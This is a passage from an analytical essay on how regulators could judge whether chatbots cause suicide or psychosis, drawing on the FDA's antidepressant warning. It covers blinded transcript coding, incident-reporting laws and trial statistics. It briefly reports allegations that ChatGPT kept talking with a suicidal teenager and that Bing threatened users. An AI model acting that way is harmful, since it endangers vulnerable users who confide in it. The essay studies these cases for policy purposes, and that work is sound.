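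The second team matters because hindsight can change how a coder reads a conversation. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, and his father is among those suing OpenAI. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). This repetition may seem sinister to a coder who knows that Mathias died, but one who doesn't might think ChatGPT was helping with an essay on Aristotle. The lawsuit makes much more direct allegations, including that Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself and that it did not end the conversation. Coders should judge those exchanges without knowing the outcome, too.

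Conversations like these also show why coders need full transcripts. A search for "suic" would miss weeks of talk about Stoic philosophy, and a lawyer's selection of the worst messages would leave out any help the chatbot offered. The FDA found the boy with the knife only because it had stopped relying on keywords and asked for every hospital admission. The equivalent for chatbots would be to start with people who had attempted suicide or been hospitalized with psychosis, then obtain their conversations with their consent or their family's. Transcripts from a comparison group of similar users would also be needed, mixed in with the others so that coders could not guess who had come to harm.

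Estimating risk also requires knowing how many people used the product. The FDA could do this with 89 cases because it knew how many patients had taken each drug and for how long, but nobody can do it with 33 lawsuits. A useful count of chatbot users would be broken down by age, hours of use, model version, and whether people confided in the chatbot or used it only for practical tasks such as finding recipes. The original coordinated cases concern GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, so it would make no sense to divide them by the number of people using ChatGPT today.

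The company holds most of this information, so the procedure depends on outsiders having access to it. In the FDA's review, the drug companies ran the searches and wrote the narratives, and the agency had the authority to ask for more. A chatbot regulator should go further and let independent researchers draw their own samples from the logs, in a secure setting that protects users' privacy. It should test that setting before relying on it, because the secure remote desktop used for Study 329 made the records hard to review.

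### Who has to report an incident

American drug makers must report serious and unexpected adverse events to the FDA within 15 days, whether or not they believe the drug was responsible. The main reporting duties for AI companies are narrower.

A 2025 California law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. This count doesn't measure what happened to users after the referral. A company could report a higher number because more of its users were suicidal, because it had more users, or because it had become better at detecting suicidal users. The company with the best detection might therefore look the most dangerous.

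Another California law of that year, SB 53, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The definition targets catastrophes, stolen models and loss of control over an AI system, so the death of one teenager after months of conversation with a chatbot would not normally qualify.

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to someone's health. But an incident counts only if the AI system led to the harm "directly or indirectly", so a company that denies this may decide it has nothing to report. The regulator would then be least likely to learn of harms whose cause is disputed.

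Drug trials avoid this problem by recording events before deciding what caused them. Under the protocol for Study 329, doctors had to record any harmful change in a patient, "whether or not considered drug related". A similar rule for chatbots could require a company to report every suicide, suicide attempt or psychiatric admission that it learns of among its recent users. Many of these events would have nothing to do with the chatbot, which is acceptable as long as the regulator knows how many users there are and doesn't count every report as a harm the chatbot caused.

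Such a rule would still miss cases the company never hears about. The FDA accepts reports directly from doctors, patients and families, and a chatbot regulator would need to do the same.

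## Judging whether the product is the cause

A regulator with a good count of events still has to work out how many would have happened without the product. The FDA could do this for antidepressants because its 89 cases came from randomised trials, whose placebo groups showed how often similar young people became suicidal without the drugs.

### The trials in children

Tarek Hammad, who analysed the trials for the FDA, published the results in 2006 with Thomas Laughren and Judith Racoosin. The 24 trials had 4,582 patients, most of them with depression and the rest with obsessive compulsive disorder, anxiety or attention deficit disorder. None of the patients died by suicide. The pooled risk ratio was 1.95 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98), and the risk difference was 0.02, or about two more patients in every hundred.

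A risk ratio of about 2 also implies that, if the drugs prevented no cases, roughly half the patients who became suicidal on a drug would have done so on placebo. The trials can't show which half a particular patient belongs to. That is a serious problem for a court considering one child's case, but a regulator making a rule for everyone can use the average effect.

Only one of the trials, the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study (TADS), had a statistically significant result by itself. In TADS, 9 of 109 patients on Prozac (fluoxetine) and 2 of 112 on placebo had suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The risk ratio is about 4.6, but the confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 21, so the true risk on Prozac could be anywhere from barely higher than on placebo to 21 times as high. One more case on placebo would have made the result non-significant.

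The TADS count may also be too low. The University of Adelaide's *Adolescent drug trial reanalysed* (2025) reports that researchers who went back to the trial's documents found that serious adverse events on Prozac, including suicidal behaviour, were more common than the original team had reported. Mad in America's *a call for evidence based fear free practice* (2025), an article on a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, counts 11 unreported suicide-related events. Adding these to the 9 would be wrong, because some may come from a separate TADS group that took Prozac together with talking therapy.

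### Why pooled trials can show what single trials cannot

Together, 24 trials can establish a risk even when 23 of them fail to do so individually. Suppose ten trials each give a drug to 200 people and a placebo to another 200, and in every trial 4 people on the drug and 2 on placebo become suicidal. Each trial has a risk ratio of 2, with an interval from about 0.4 to 11, which is so wide that the trial provides almost no information. Combined, the trials have 40 cases among 2,000 people on the drug and 20 among 2,000 on placebo. The ratio is still 2, but the interval narrows to 1.2 to 3.4, because chance could easily produce a gap of two cases in one trial but is unlikely to produce the same gap in the same direction in all ten.

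Hammad and colleagues compared drug with placebo within each trial, then averaged those comparisons, giving more weight to trials with more information. Simply adding up the cases across trials can be misleading when the trials differ. If a trial of very ill patients put most of them on the drug, and a trial of healthier patients put most of them on placebo, the combined totals would make a harmless drug look dangerous.

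Khan and colleagues describe the evidence before the 2004 committee as "mixed and inconclusive" and lacking statistical significance. Stone, Mosholder and Hammad (2026), in *In Defense of the Boxed Warning*, reply with the pooled ratio of 1.95 and its interval. (All three used to work at the FDA, and Hammad is defending his own analysis.) The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since Khan's description is roughly right for the individual trials and the reply is about all of them together. But the committee was deciding about the drugs as a class, so the pooled result was the relevant one. A non-significant result from a small trial is usually weak evidence either way, so it doesn't show that the drug is safe.

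Khan and colleagues would have a better case if they challenged the pooling itself. Their reading list includes an article on sparse-data bias, which occurs when some statistical methods exaggerate ratios because there are few events. With 89 cases across two dozen trials, the true ratio could well be somewhat lower than 1.95. This bias seems unlikely to have produced the whole effect, because the risk difference is much less prone to it and was also statistically significant.

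A second team, Bridge and colleagues (2007), found a smaller effect. *Clinical response and risk for reported suicidal ideation and suicide attempts* pooled 27 paediatric trials and estimated the excess risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts at 0.7 percentage points (interval 0.1 to 1.3), or one extra patient for every 143 treated. The excess was 0.9 points in depression, 0.5 in obsessive compulsive disorder and 0.7 in other anxiety disorders, and none of the three was statistically significant alone. Either side could quote this paper, but the three estimates are so similar that the natural interpretation is a single small effect that was too hard to detect in any one illness.

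Psychiatric News' *Antidepressant Data Review Finds Benefits Trump Risks* noted that the statistical model used by Bridge's team gave a smaller risk difference than the FDA's. Methods that average risk differences tend to give the most weight to trials with very few events, because those trials look the most precise, and this pulls the average towards zero. So the FDA's two in a hundred may be a little high and Bridge's 0.7 a little low.

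Bridge and colleagues also pooled the data on benefits. In depression, 61 per cent of patients improved on a drug and 50 per cent on placebo, according to NEJM Clinician's *Slightly increased risk for suicidal ideation with antidepressant use*. The gap was wider in obsessive compulsive disorder (52 against 32 per cent) and widest in other anxiety disorders (69 against 39). Bridge and colleagues concluded that the benefits were much greater than the risks. The percentages alone can't establish that, because an improved score on a rating scale and a suicide attempt are not equally important. But they show that the balance was least favourable for depression, the main reason for prescribing the drugs.

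The risk has not disappeared with later trials. Cochrane's *How effective and safe are newer generation antidepressants in children and adolescents* summarises Sarah Hetrick and colleagues' 2021 review of 26 trials with 6,930 participants. According to Mad in America, the review found a small but statistically significant increase in suicide attempts on SSRIs, and benefits so small that patients might not notice them. But the few newer trials that used structured suicide interviews found no excess risk.

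### The age gradient

The FDA based its 2007 proposal to extend the warning on trials in adults. *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (Stone, Laughren and colleagues, 2009) contains the full analysis, which covered 372 placebo-controlled trials with 99,231 participants. The table gives its odds ratios for people with psychiatric disorders, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. Odds ratios are almost the same as risk ratios when an event is this rare.

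| Age | Suicidal thoughts or behaviour | Suicidal behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.62 (0.97 to 2.71) | 2.30 (1.04 to 5.09) |
| 25 to 64 | 0.79 (0.64 to 0.98) | 1.03 (0.68 to 1.58) |
| 65 and over | 0.37 (0.18 to 0.76) | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.58) |

The figure of 0.06 for suicidal behaviour in older people is not strong evidence, because it comes from one case on the drugs and seven on placebo.

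If researchers check enough age groups, one will show an increased risk by chance. Stone and colleagues guarded against this by fixing the order of their tests. They would test all adults first and, if they found no increase, test the under-25s, the group most like the children. They found no increase among all adults, so they tested the under-25s.

Both sides have found support in the results for under-25s. Khan and colleagues write that the adult data also failed to reach significance, which is true of the odds ratio for suicidal thoughts and behaviour together. Stone, Mosholder and Hammad call the findings "unambiguous" and cite the odds ratio of 2.3 for behaviour. But the main outcome was thoughts and behaviour together, and the confidence interval for its odds ratio just includes 1. The risk difference from the same 85 cases, about five per thousand, was significant. Because the main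 result was significant on one scale but not the other, it is borderline, and "unambiguous" is too strong.

The evidence for a trend with age is stronger. The odds ratio fell by 2.6 per cent with each year of age for suicidality and by 4.6 per cent for suicidal behaviour. Chance would very rarely produce trends this steep. The results for young adults also fall between those for children and the middle-aged, which makes both sets of trials more believable.

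The adult results also count against reporting bias. Side effects bring 45-year-olds to the clinic too, but their reported suicidality was lower on the drugs. Extra reporting should also inflate the odds ratio for suicidal thoughts alone more than the one for behaviour, but among under-25s the ratios were 1.19 for thoughts alone and 2.30 for behaviour.

Stone and colleagues suggest that the drugs have two separate effects, relieving depression in some patients and provoking suicidal thoughts or acts in others. Among the under-25s, the increase in suicidal behaviour was most marked in people whose disorder was not depression, who had less to gain from relief of depression. The paediatric trials offer some support, as Spielmans and colleagues report that agitation or hostility was also more common on the drugs than on placebo (odds ratio 1.79). If this is right, the drugs could harm some middle-aged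 people and save others even though their average effect at that age is close to zero.

### What the trials leave out

The children's trials lasted between 4 and 16 weeks, and most of the adult trials lasted 8 to 10, but many patients take antidepressants for years. The drugs could raise the risk of suicidal behaviour in the first month and still lower it over a decade by preventing relapses.

Most trials also excluded patients who were already suicidal. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Dawson and Pies, 2026) attributes this to drug companies' fear of legal and medical liability. The exclusion leaves the least evidence about the patients whose doctors face the hardest decision. A drug that adds two cases per hundred among mildly suicidal teenagers might have a better or worse effect on those who have already attempted suicide.

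Eight people died by suicide in the 372 adult trials. The odds ratio was 2.13, with a confidence interval from 0.41 to 10.99, so the results are consistent with the drugs more than halving the risk of suicide or multiplying it by ten.

Dawson and Pies object to the word "suicidality" because it combines passing thoughts with serious attempts, and most people who think about suicide do not kill themselves. This is a reasonable complaint about how people use the 2004 figure, but it doesn't show that the combined measure exaggerated the danger. In young adults the measure understated it, because the increase in suicidal behaviour was larger than the increase in suicidal thoughts.

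### Why studies of health records disagree

Health records cover the patients and years that trials miss, but they bring back confounding by indication. Stone and colleagues describe a study in which Mark Olfson and colleagues examined severely depressed patients. Antidepressants were associated with suicide attempts and deaths among patients aged 6 to 18, but with neither among adults. The drugs may have endangered the children, or doctors may have prescribed them mainly to the children already in most danger.

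*Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidal behaviour* (Lagerberg, Fazel and colleagues, 2021) tried to avoid the problem by comparing each person with himself or herself at different times, using Swedish records of 538,577 people who had started an SSRI. A person's genes and childhood are the same before and after a prescription, so they can't distort this comparison, but changes in the illness can. Suicidal behaviour was more common in the first year of treatment than in a single month one year before it began, but less common in the month just after starting than in the month just before. People tend to start treatment when they are at their worst, so a pill with no effect would probably look harmful compared with a calm month a year earlier and helpful compared with the month just before treatment.

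A newer method, target trial emulation, reduces some of these errors. Researchers describe the randomised trial they would like to run, including who could join, what each group would do and when follow-up would start, and then imitate each part using patients' records. *Effect of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor treatment following diagnosis of depression* (Lagerberg, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to 162,267 people in Stockholm County, aged 6 to 59, who had been diagnosed with depression and had not collected an antidepressant for at least a year.

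One group was the 52,917 people who started an SSRI within 28 days of the diagnosis, and the other was everyone else. Follow-up for the SSRI group began when they collected the pills. To compare people at similar stages of illness, the researchers gave the others start dates with the same spread of delays after diagnosis. The researchers then counted hospital visits for suicide attempts, and deaths by suicide, over the next 12 weeks.

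The researchers used weights instead of random assignment to make the groups comparable. Among those who started an SSRI, 43 per cent had recently taken sleeping pills or other sedatives, compared with 22 per cent of the rest, which suggests they were in worse health. The researchers counted an SSRI starter on sedatives as less than one person and a starter without them as more than one, and did the reverse in the other group. After they weighted for this and about twenty other characteristics, the shares on sedatives were 30 and 29 per cent.

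Among those aged 6 to 17, the weighted risk of suicidal behaviour was 2.26 per cent for those who started an SSRI and 0.78 per cent for those who did not, a risk ratio of 2.90 (interval 1.72 to 4.91). The ratio was 1.59 among those aged 18 to 24, and older people showed no clear effect. The trials found much the same age pattern, although they are a different kind of evidence.

The records did not include the severity of each person's depression. Swedish guidelines recommend talking therapy first for mild and moderate depression, so an early prescription is a hint that the case was serious. Lagerberg and colleagues think this is especially likely for children, because doctors already worry about giving them SSRIs. The age pattern, which looks like confirmation of the trials, could therefore partly result from this caution. A warning can also bias later evidence about the risk it describes,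 because if doctors respond by keeping the drug for their sickest young patients, it will look more dangerous in the records from then on.

They also calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away their main estimate for all ages, a risk ratio of 1.69 among people who kept to their treatment. After accounting for everything in the weights, the factor would need to be linked to both SSRI use and suicidal behaviour by risk ratios of about 2.8. They describe this as a moderate amount of confounding. Severe depression might be linked that strongly to both.

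The study included 4,221 people with a history of suicidal behaviour, a group that trials exclude. Their risk ratio was 1.17, but the interval, 0.58 to 2.34, is too wide to show whether their risk was higher or lower.

Dawson and Pies reviewed 13 studies that followed individual patients, including four using trial data and six using national registers. They concluded that antidepressants are protective overall in adults and do not increase completed suicide in young people. The conclusion about adults is plausible, though the register studies behind much of it share the weaknesses just described. The conclusion about young people is less certain, because suicide is so rare in these studies that they could hardly have detected an increase. Finding no increase in suicides is also compatible with the trials, which found an increase in suicidal thoughts and attempts but had no deaths to compare.

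It is fair to conclude that antidepressants cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour in a small number of people under 25 during the first weeks or months of treatment. Among children, the number is probably between one and two in every hundred treated. Researchers still don't know whether the drugs cause or prevent deaths in people under 25. Reaching even this limited conclusion took hundreds of randomised trials.

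### How many deaths to expect among chatbot users

A regulator of chatbots has to begin with the base rate. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users who are typical of that population, and it has no effect on their risk of suicide. About 14,000 of them will still die by suicide each year. If half of all users open the chatbot on a given day, about 7,000 of the 14,000 will have used it on the day they died, and some of their last conversations will be disturbing to read.

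A few dozen lawsuits therefore can't show that a chatbot raises the suicide rate, and neither could a few thousand. But the base rate can also hide a real effect. If the chatbot increased every user's risk by 10 per cent, it would cause 1,400 deaths a year, and the total would be 15,400. To detect the increase, a regulator would have to know how many deaths to expect without the chatbot, and its users may be younger, richer or lonelier than average. An error of 10 per cent in that estimate could hide all 1,400 extra deaths, or make it look as if the chatbot had caused that many when it had caused none.

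A fairly small number of reports can be enough to identify the cause of a harm that almost never happens without the product. Doctors recognised the damage done by thalidomide, a sedative of the 1950s, in this way, because the limb defects it caused in babies were otherwise extremely rare. Some users' delusions about chatbots may seem equally distinctive, though the chatbot may have changed only the subject of the delusion and not caused the illness. A person who would once have heard messages from the radio might now get them from ChatGPT.

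### Trials of chatbots

The best-known chatbot trials measure mood and loneliness, which vary enough for a trial of a few hundred people to be informative. In an encouraging one published in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to a waiting list or to Therabot, a chatbot the team had built to deliver therapy. After four weeks, depression scores on a 27-point scale had fallen by 6.1 points among the depressed Therabot users and by 2.6 points among those on the waiting list. The benefit was still there at eight weeks.

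This is good evidence that a chatbot can help people, with two reservations. A waiting list is a much weaker comparison than a placebo, because everyone on it knows they are getting nothing, and some of the improvement with Therabot may have come from expecting to improve. Staff also read the conversations and contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, whereas someone confiding in a general-purpose chatbot has no such staff.

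Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues also found benefits from companion chatbots. In one experiment, talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. They measured loneliness right after the conversation in that experiment, and over a week in another. People could feel less lonely after each chat and still become lonelier over a year if the chats gradually replace friends.

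Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, working with OpenAI, ran a longer experiment, also published in 2025. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or talk to one of two voices, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject. The assignments made no clear difference to loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But participants who chose to use ChatGPT more ended up worse on all four.

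News reports concentrated on the heavy users. But the researchers randomised the voice and the topic, and let each participant decide how much to use the chatbot. The finding about heavy use is therefore observational, even though it comes from a randomised trial, and it may only show that lonely people talk to chatbots more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

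None of these trials could detect an effect on suicide. The base rate predicts about 0.01 deaths among 981 people over four weeks, or one death for every hundred such trials. Suicidal thoughts are common enough to study in larger samples, and researchers could pool results across trials, as the FDA did, if the separate teams had asked about those thoughts in the same way. Researchers could include the same short set of questions in every chatbot trial, even those about something else, and publish the answers by group at very little cost.

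### Surveys and cohort studies

Roy Perlis and colleagues published a survey of 20,847 American adults in January 2026. Respondents who used generative AI every day had about 30 per cent higher odds of at least moderate depression than non-users. They reported their AI use and their depressive symptoms at the same time, so the survey can't show which came first.

In a 2024 paper, Shunsen Huang and colleagues surveyed the same 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice, which let them examine whether mental health problems or dependence on AI came first. Adolescents with more mental health problems at first were more dependent on AI later, but those more dependent on AI at first did not have more mental health problems later, once the researchers accounted for their initial mental health. This suggests that distress leads to chatbot use more than the reverse, and it is a reason to be suspicious of the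 American survey. It doesn't settle the matter, since dependence on AI for homework may have little in common with months of intimate conversation, and an average over thousands of adolescents could easily miss severe harm to a few of them.

Antidepressants may have harmed some patients and helped others with little change in the average outcome, and chatbots could be doing the same. Therabot's success is compatible with the claims in the lawsuits, because a chatbot might relieve mild depression in most people who confide in it but make things much worse for a person who is becoming psychotic.

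### Designs that could settle more

A chatbot company can run randomised trials on a scale no drug company could afford, because it already releases changes to some users before others. Suppose it has designed a feature that detects growing distress over many sessions and connects the user to a human counsellor. It could switch the feature on for a random half of its users and for the rest a year later.

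If the company followed 100 million users for a year, it would expect about 7,000 suicides in each half at the base rate. If the feature prevented 5 per cent of them, the half with the feature would have 6,650. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 230, so a gap of 350 would be convincing. The company would have to match its accounts to death records, which raises privacy problems. It could study suicide attempts with far fewer people, because attempts are more common. About 0.6 per cent of American adults report one in a given year. Detecting a 10 per cent reduction in attempts would take roughly 250,000 people in each half, all of whom could agree in advance to answer a yearly questionnaire.

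Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock published a small trial of this kind in 2019. It involved users of Koko, a mental health app, whose posts suggested that they were in crisis. All of them received referrals to crisis services, and a random half also got a short automated exchange about what was putting them off using one. Among the 41 per cent who answered a follow-up a few hours later, the exchange increased the use of crisis services by 23 per cent. The low response rate makes the true effect uncertain, and using a crisis service does not necessarily make someone safer. Still, the trial shows that researchers can randomise a safety feature among people in serious distress without leaving anyone with less help than before.

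Such a trial tests the feature and not the whole chatbot, but it can still provide evidence about cause. If a company randomly gave half its users a version that agreed with them less, and that half had fewer psychiatric admissions, then the chatbot's agreeableness had been causing some of the admissions. Companies routinely run such experiments to see which version people use most, but people may be better off with a version they use less, so the regulator would need to insist that the trial measure health outcomes.

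To test the whole product, researchers could pay a random half of volunteers to give it up for a while. Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this with Facebook in 2018 and found that four weeks without it made people slightly happier. A similar trial with companion chatbots would provide the missing comparison group of people who don't use one. But the most attached users would probably refuse the money, and those who accepted might feel worse for a month only because they missed the chatbot.

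For outcomes that are too rare or too slow for any of these trials, a regulator could ask for a target trial emulation that links chatbot logs to health records, with users' consent. The comparison group should be people who were similarly distressed and looked for help elsewhere, such as on a telephone helpline or an online forum. The Swedish study had no measure of how depressed each patient was before the first pill. Chatbot logs often contain one, because many people explain what is wrong in their first conversation, before the product has had much chance to affect them. Blinded raters could score the severity of distress in those opening messages and in first calls to the helpline.

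## Deciding whether to act before the cause is settled

Even a quick study of chatbots and suicide attempts would take a year or more. Before it is finished, a regulator could make the mistake of warning people about a harmless chatbot or of staying silent about one that is hurting them. Even a warning about a real danger can leave people worse off if they react badly to it.

Before 2003 the FDA worried mainly about false alarms. Victor Motus killed himself a week after a doctor diagnosed him with depression and gave him the SSRI Zoloft. His widow sued the manufacturer, Pfizer, for failing to warn doctors properly, and on appeal the FDA took Pfizer's side. The agency told the court that it had three times considered and rejected the claim that such drugs cause suicide, and that it would not have let Pfizer add a warning saying so (Miller 2003, *FDA Should Propose Rule on Federal Preemption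 of Failure-to-Warn Lawsuits*). It argued that warnings without scientific support could "deprive patients of beneficial, possibly lifesaving treatment".

Later trial data suggest that the FDA was roughly right about most adults and wrong about people under 25. The case also shows that a warning may have no effect. Motus's doctor had not read Zoloft's label, which already mentioned suicide attempts in the trials but added that the drug had not necessarily caused them.

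The consumer group Public Citizen was more worried about failing to warn. It objected to a proposal, described in an FDA rule (2008), to let companies strengthen a warning without prior approval only if they had sufficient evidence of a causal link. Public Citizen argued that this would delay changes that might give doctors and patients early warning of a hazard. Daniel Pine and the other opponents of the boxed warning in 2004 were worried about the third mistake. They accepted that the risk was real but expected the box to keep children from treatment.

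### The sums for 1,000 patients

The pooled trials allow a rough comparison. Suppose doctors treat 1,000 depressed young people. On the FDA's figures, about 20 more of them will have suicidal thoughts or behaviour than if they had taken a placebo. About 110 more will respond, meaning that they improve enough to meet the trial's definition, since the response rates that NEJM Clinician reported for depression were 61 and 50 per cent. (The 20 comes from trials in several disorders and the 110 from depression alone, so the two don't match perfectly.)

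Suppose a warning leads 20 per cent of these patients to go without the drug and has no other effect. It would prevent 4 events but lose 22 responses. Suppose another warning deters nobody but gets families and doctors to watch closely enough to prevent 30 per cent of the extra events. It would prevent 6 events and lose no responses. Both percentages are invented, and researchers disagree about the real ones.

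Most warnings would probably do some of each. Let H be the extra events and B the extra responses per 1,000 treated, d the share of patients deterred, and m the share of extra events that monitoring prevents among those who still take the drug. Then:

Events avoided = H × [d + m × (1 − d)]

Responses lost = B × d

To compare the two, someone has to decide how many lost responses, w, are as bad as one event. The warning does more good than harm if w is larger than the number of responses lost divided by the number of events avoided. The last column below gives this break-even figure. The last two rows use the smaller risk in depression, 9 per 1,000, from *Clinical response and risk for reported suicidal ideation and suicide attempts*.

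| Extra events (H) | Deterred (d) | Prevented by monitoring (m) | Events avoided | Responses lost | Break-even w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 0 | 4 | 22 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 30% | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20% | 30% | 8.8 | 22 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 5% | 30% | 6.7 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 20% | 0 | 1.8 | 22 | 12.2 |
| 9 | 20% | 30% | 4.0 | 22 | 5.6 |

The break-even figure in the first row is B divided by H, so it would be 5.5 whether the warning deterred 2 per cent of patients or 90. A warning that only deters people is therefore worth giving only if the drug does more harm than good to the people it deters. Anyone who thinks this is true of the average young patient should want doctors to stop prescribing the drug, because a warning doesn't go far enough.

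Supporters of the warning could reply that it would deter the wrong prescriptions more than the right ones. If the 200 deterred patients were mildly ill and treatment would have produced only 40 extra responses per 1,000, the warning would lose 8 responses instead of 22, and the break-even figure would fall to 2. But if the warning mostly discouraged family doctors from prescribing in places without a child psychiatrist, the deterred patients might be quite ill. If treatment would have produced 200 extra responses per 1,000 among them, the warning would lose 40 responses, and the break-even figure would be 10.

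The formula probably underestimates the benefit of monitoring, because a watchful parent can help prevent an event without knowing whether the drug caused it. If monitoring prevented 30 per cent of all 40 events per 1,000 patients on the drugs, rather than 30 per cent of only the extra 20, it would avoid 12 events.

B is uncertain too. The 95 per cent interval for the benefit in depression runs from 71 to 149 responses per 1,000, so the break-even figure in the first row could be from about 3.6 to 7.5.

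No trial can determine w, because how heavily to weigh a suicidal event against a response is a value judgement. In *Antidepressants in children*, Menkes, Mansfield and Jureidini (2008) criticised the conclusion that benefits greatly exceeded risks because it treated the two as equal and opposite. They argued that a patient might need only a few more points of improvement on a scale to count as a responder, while becoming suicidal is probably a much bigger change. They also objected that the analysis counted a child with two or three suicidal acts only once. David Brent, who worked on that analysis, also cautioned that "response is not the same as remission", Psychiatric News reported. On the other hand, many of the suicidal events were thoughts that passed, and a teenager who doesn't respond may lose a year of school or attempt suicide later.

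*Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* asks how many children should benefit to justify one extra child harmed. If one person answers three and another answers ten, they could accept every number in the first row and still disagree about the warning. A regulator should therefore publish the weight it used so that people can challenge that choice.

### How much proof a warning needs

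The calculation so far assumes that the drug's effect is known. If the regulator isn't sure that the product causes any harm, it has to multiply the events avoided by the probability that it does. It doesn't have to adjust the lost responses this way, because a warning deters people whether or not it is true.

The same evidence can justify one measure and not another. Suppose one event is as bad as ten lost responses, and the drug causes either 20 extra events or none. The warning in the third row of the table is worth giving if the chance of harm is above 25 per cent. If it did not improve monitoring, the chance would have to be above 55 per cent. If it improved monitoring and deterred only 5 per cent of patients, a chance of 8 per cent would be enough.

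American labelling rules generally require less proof for a warning than for a contraindication. The eCFR's *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling*, which covers older drugs, requires a company to add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence linking the drug to a serious hazard, and "a causal relationship need not have been proved". A contraindication requires known hazards. The FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) adds that, where the reaction has already been observed, the causal relationship behind a contraindication should ordinarily be well established. The higher standard makes sense because a contraindication is meant to deter everyone in the group it covers from using the drug, so if the hazard isn't real, they lose the drug's whole benefit.

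The guidance also lists the evidence that can justify a warning, including a higher rate of events than on placebo, a plausible mechanism, and a problem that stops when the patient stops the drug and returns when they resume it. A psychiatrist could look for this last pattern in a patient whose delusions involve a chatbot. One patient would be weak evidence, since psychosis comes and goes and people may return to the chatbot because they are getting worse, but the same pattern in dozens of patients would be harder to dismiss.

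The decision to act should not depend on whether a result is statistically significant. In *Bayesian approaches to the value of information*, Claxton (1999) criticized drug regulation for demanding arbitrary amounts of information and applying the same standards to very different technologies. A result that just misses significance may be enough to justify a warning about a grave harm if the warning has few drawbacks, but it may be far too weak to justify banning something that helps most of its users.

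### When waiting for a study is worth it

Economists call the benefit of deciding with better evidence the *value of information*. A study has this value only if it could change the decision, and waiting for its results delays any benefit of acting.

If there is a 50 per cent chance that the drug is harmful, and 1,000 young people start treatment each year, the warning with the 25 per cent threshold produces an average net gain of 22 responses a year. If the drug is harmful, the warning avoids 8.8 events a year, worth 88 responses, but loses 22 responses, for a net gain of 66. If the drug is harmless, the warning only loses the 22 responses. On present evidence, the regulator should therefore warn.

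A study that settled whether the drug was harmful would let the regulator warn only if it was, for an average gain of 33 responses a year. That is 11 more than the 22 a year it would gain by warning without the study. But if the regulator stays silent for a year while the study runs, it loses that year's 22. Waiting is therefore better only if the result stays useful for more than two years after the study ends.

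The regulator could also warn immediately, run the study anyway, and withdraw the warning if the drug proved harmless. It would gain 22 in the first year and 33 a year afterwards, which is more than it would gain by waiting or by warning permanently. Waiting is better only if the warning would spoil the study or be hard to reverse. A warning can distort health records by changing who gets the drug, and parents may remember a frightening headline long after the label has changed.

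A regulator makes a similar calculation when deciding whether to let a treatment onto the market. *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008) suggests that waiting can have value even when a new technology looks worthwhile on present evidence. Krebs, Bubela and McPhail (2025), in *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, would call the evidence for a new drug sufficient once patients would lose at least as much health by waiting for more research as they would gain from it. In their example, a new treatment cures an estimated 65 per cent of patients and the standard one 55 per cent, but the estimates are so uncertain that the standard treatment does better in five of ten simulated cases. A trial would take two years to run and report. Of the 500 patients who need treatment each year, 400 in the first year and all 500 in the second would get the standard treatment,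 which is probably worse.

The FDA faced this choice in early 2004, when Andrew Mosholder wanted to act and his superiors wanted to wait for the Columbia experts to reclassify the reported events. The reclassification probably didn't change the decision, but nobody could have known that the excess risk would still be there afterward. The FDA asked for an ordinary warning in March, while the experts were still working, and so came close to warning and studying at the same time. This seems the right choice given what the agency knew.

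If a chatbot's maker replaces the model after six months, a finding about the old version can't justify waiting a year to warn users. Research on a lasting feature, such as a memory of past conversations or a tendency to agree with the user, is more useful. Waiting can also do more harm than it does with a drug, because doctors prescribe a new drug to one patient at a time, while a company can send an update to hundreds of millions of people in a week.

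### Precaution and evidence in AI policy

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly and evidence about their effects arrives slowly, so governments must either act early and risk adopting useless or harmful rules, or wait for conclusive evidence and leave people exposed to harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, but others have argued for several responses.

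Some people would act as soon as a serious harm is plausible. They point out that the company selling a product usually holds most of the evidence about it and has little reason to look for problems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study the harms that are easiest to measure. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". If proof comes only after the damage, it seems fairer to make the company show that its product is safe.

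Britain's advice in June 2003 against giving paroxetine to depressed children is a good example of precaution working. The regulator had a signal of harm and no evidence that the drug helped these patients. When a drug has almost no benefit, patients lose little by avoiding it, so even a modest chance of harm is enough to justify advising against it. Britain left Prozac available because it did seem to help.

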